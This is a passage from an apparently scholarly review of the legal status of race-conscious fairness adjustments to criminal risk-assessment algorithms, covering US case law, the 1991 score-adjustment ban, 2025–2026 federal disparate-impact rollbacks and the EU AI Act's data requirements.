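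A court would have trouble justifying a fairness adjustment on the ground that society as a whole has disadvantaged Black defendants, because the Supreme Court has rejected that as a sufficient reason. The Supreme Court has, however, accepted remedies for a government body's own past discrimination. Building on this distinction, Ho and Xiang (2020) warn in *Affirmative Algorithms* that judges will probably treat fairness adjustments as "algorithmic affirmative action", and that under the admissions cases people must be considered individually and race cannot be given a fixed numerical weight. They think the cases about government contracts are more promising, because those allow numerical remedies in proportion to the discrimination for which the government body was responsible.

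Applying that to risk assessment would require much the same evidence as choosing a good baseline. A city would have to show how much its own police had inflated Black defendants' records, and correct them by that amount. Berk and colleagues' map goes further and removes every difference between the groups, including differences in age, so it is hard to call it narrowly tailored to biased policing. A correction limited to drug arrests and based on measured detection rates in the city would have a better chance of qualifying.

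### The ban on adjusting test scores

Congress has already outlawed a very similar adjustment in employment testing. During the 1980s, the US Employment Service gave job applicants an aptitude test and reported their percentile within their own racial group. A Black applicant who did better than 70 percent of Black applicants got the same score as a White applicant who did better than 70 percent of White applicants. Optimal transport does the same thing when there is a single predictor. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned adjusting scores, using different cutoffs, or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race.

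The ban doesn't apply to bail hearings, but a company would probably break it by mapping Black applicants' test results onto those of White applicants, or by passing the top 28 percent of each group. It is less clear that the ban covers training a hiring classifier on one group's records, because the company would score every applicant in the same way.

### Hellman and Kim on lawful uses of race

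Some legal scholars think developers are too afraid of using race. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that racial classifications only sometimes amount to treating people differently because of race. In one of her examples, unstable housing might predict reoffending among White people but not among Black people. A classifier given each person's race could use housing only for White people, which would make it more accurate and reduce unfair errors.

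Berk and colleagues hope that courts would accept their use of race, and they cite Hellman, whose argument gives them limited support. She defends using race so that a classifier can learn what a fact means in each group, but White-only training prevents it from learning any such difference. Her argument fits a separate rule for each group better than a single White standard.

Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, distinguishes being conscious of race from classifying people by it. Governments collect racial data in the census, and employers may advertise more widely to attract more diverse applicants. Judges don't normally apply strict scrutiny to such actions, because race doesn't decide what happens to any individual. Kim argues that a developer may likewise consider race when choosing data or defining the outcome. She thinks Bent (2020, *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal*) and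 Ho and Xiang are wrong to look for a justification before asking whether a design choice discriminates at all.

Kim adds that a prediction problem has no single correct model. Two equally accurate classifiers can disagree about many people, and even adding or removing one training case can change someone else's forecast. A White defendant therefore can't easily claim a right to the forecast another classifier would have given him. This legal argument is persuasive, but it also undermines the Pareto claim. If White offenders were not due any particular forecast, it is unclear what it means to say that their forecasts have not changed.

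Kim's account offers a reasonable defence of choosing cleaner training records, although selecting people solely by race is cruder than selecting them by how police treated them. She calls using race at the moment of prediction a grey area, and the mapping step falls there at best. She also thinks affirmative action cases are a poor guide to criminal justice, because it imposes punishment rather than distributing opportunities. Kim wrote before the Harvard ruling, which was about individual admissions decisions and didn't settle how developers may choose training data. Even so, a lawyer advising a court today would probably be more cautious than she was.

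### Federal policy on disparate impact in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, federal rules also gave courts and police departments a reason to reduce racial gaps. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful, whatever the motive, if it harms one group more than another without adequate justification. Rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applied this doctrine to organisations that received federal money. A 2001 Supreme Court decision barred private individuals from suing under those rules, but federal agencies could still enforce them.

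In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 told agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Department of Justice removed it from its Title VI rules that December, arguing that it pushed organisations to consider race in order to avoid unequal results. The Department of Transportation (2026) did the same in June, and the Education Department did so in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The health department has issued a similar final rule (KFF, *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). By August, the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). Law360 reports in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* that the federal employment commission has sent the White House a proposal to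 drop its disparate-impact guidelines for employers.

The Justice Department's change matters most for risk assessment because the agency funds many police departments and courts. It will no longer take action against a recipient only because a classifier flags a larger share of Black offenders than of White ones. It also deleted an affirmative action provision that had allowed, and sometimes required, recipients to use race to overcome unequal effects. A court could have cited that provision to defend a baseline method.

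These changes don't outlaw race-conscious design. Disparate-impact claims also remain part of federal employment law, because Congress wrote them into the same 1991 Act that banned score adjustments, and agencies can't repeal statutes. Still, an American court now faces less risk of federal action if it leaves a racial gap alone, and more if it uses race to close one.

### Training data under the EU AI Act

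European law addresses the data more directly. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats certain tools for assessing a person's risk of offending or reoffending as high-risk, and bans those that do this solely from profiling or personality traits. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Ceccon and colleagues complain that nobody has defined what these duties mean in practice, so a developer can't tell how much checking is enough.

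The Act also requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Training a classifier on one group clearly seems to violate the requirement for representative data. The developer could reply that including the other groups' records would have violated the requirement on errors, and could keep those groups in the test data. Ceccon and colleagues found in experiments that biased labels did more damage than missing groups, which gives this reply some support. They think research and policy overemphasize representation. A regulator might accept the developer's reply if the developer had measured the label bias, but probably not if the developer had only assumed it.

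Race is harder to use in Europe. The Act, as adopted, lets developers process such sensitive data only in exceptional cases, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. That exception might cover a one-off study of detection rates, but it fits less well when a court needs every defendant's race to decide whose record to rewrite.

Developers now have more time to work this out. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as criminal risk assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

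### Use in practice

No jurisdiction is known to have used a risk tool trained on a baseline group. Berk and Elzarka thought courts might apply their approach immediately, but they presented it as a demonstration. Local officials had chosen the cost ratio only provisionally, and some decisions about predictors were still open. Berk and colleagues likewise describe their results as an illustration.

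Berk and Elzarka's example of public opposition comes from a city that already had a conventional risk tool. By their account, the tool had allowed much lighter supervision of low-risk people on probation, who were disproportionately Black, and officials had removed postal codes from it nearly a decade earlier. Activists still organised a rally against it, and explaining that postal codes were not used did little to change their minds. Berk and Elzarka hoped that treating everyone as White would win over enough critics for a city council or an advisory board to approve a tool, even if some opposition remained. They also warned that using such a tool before lawyers had clarified its status "may be an invitation for litigation".
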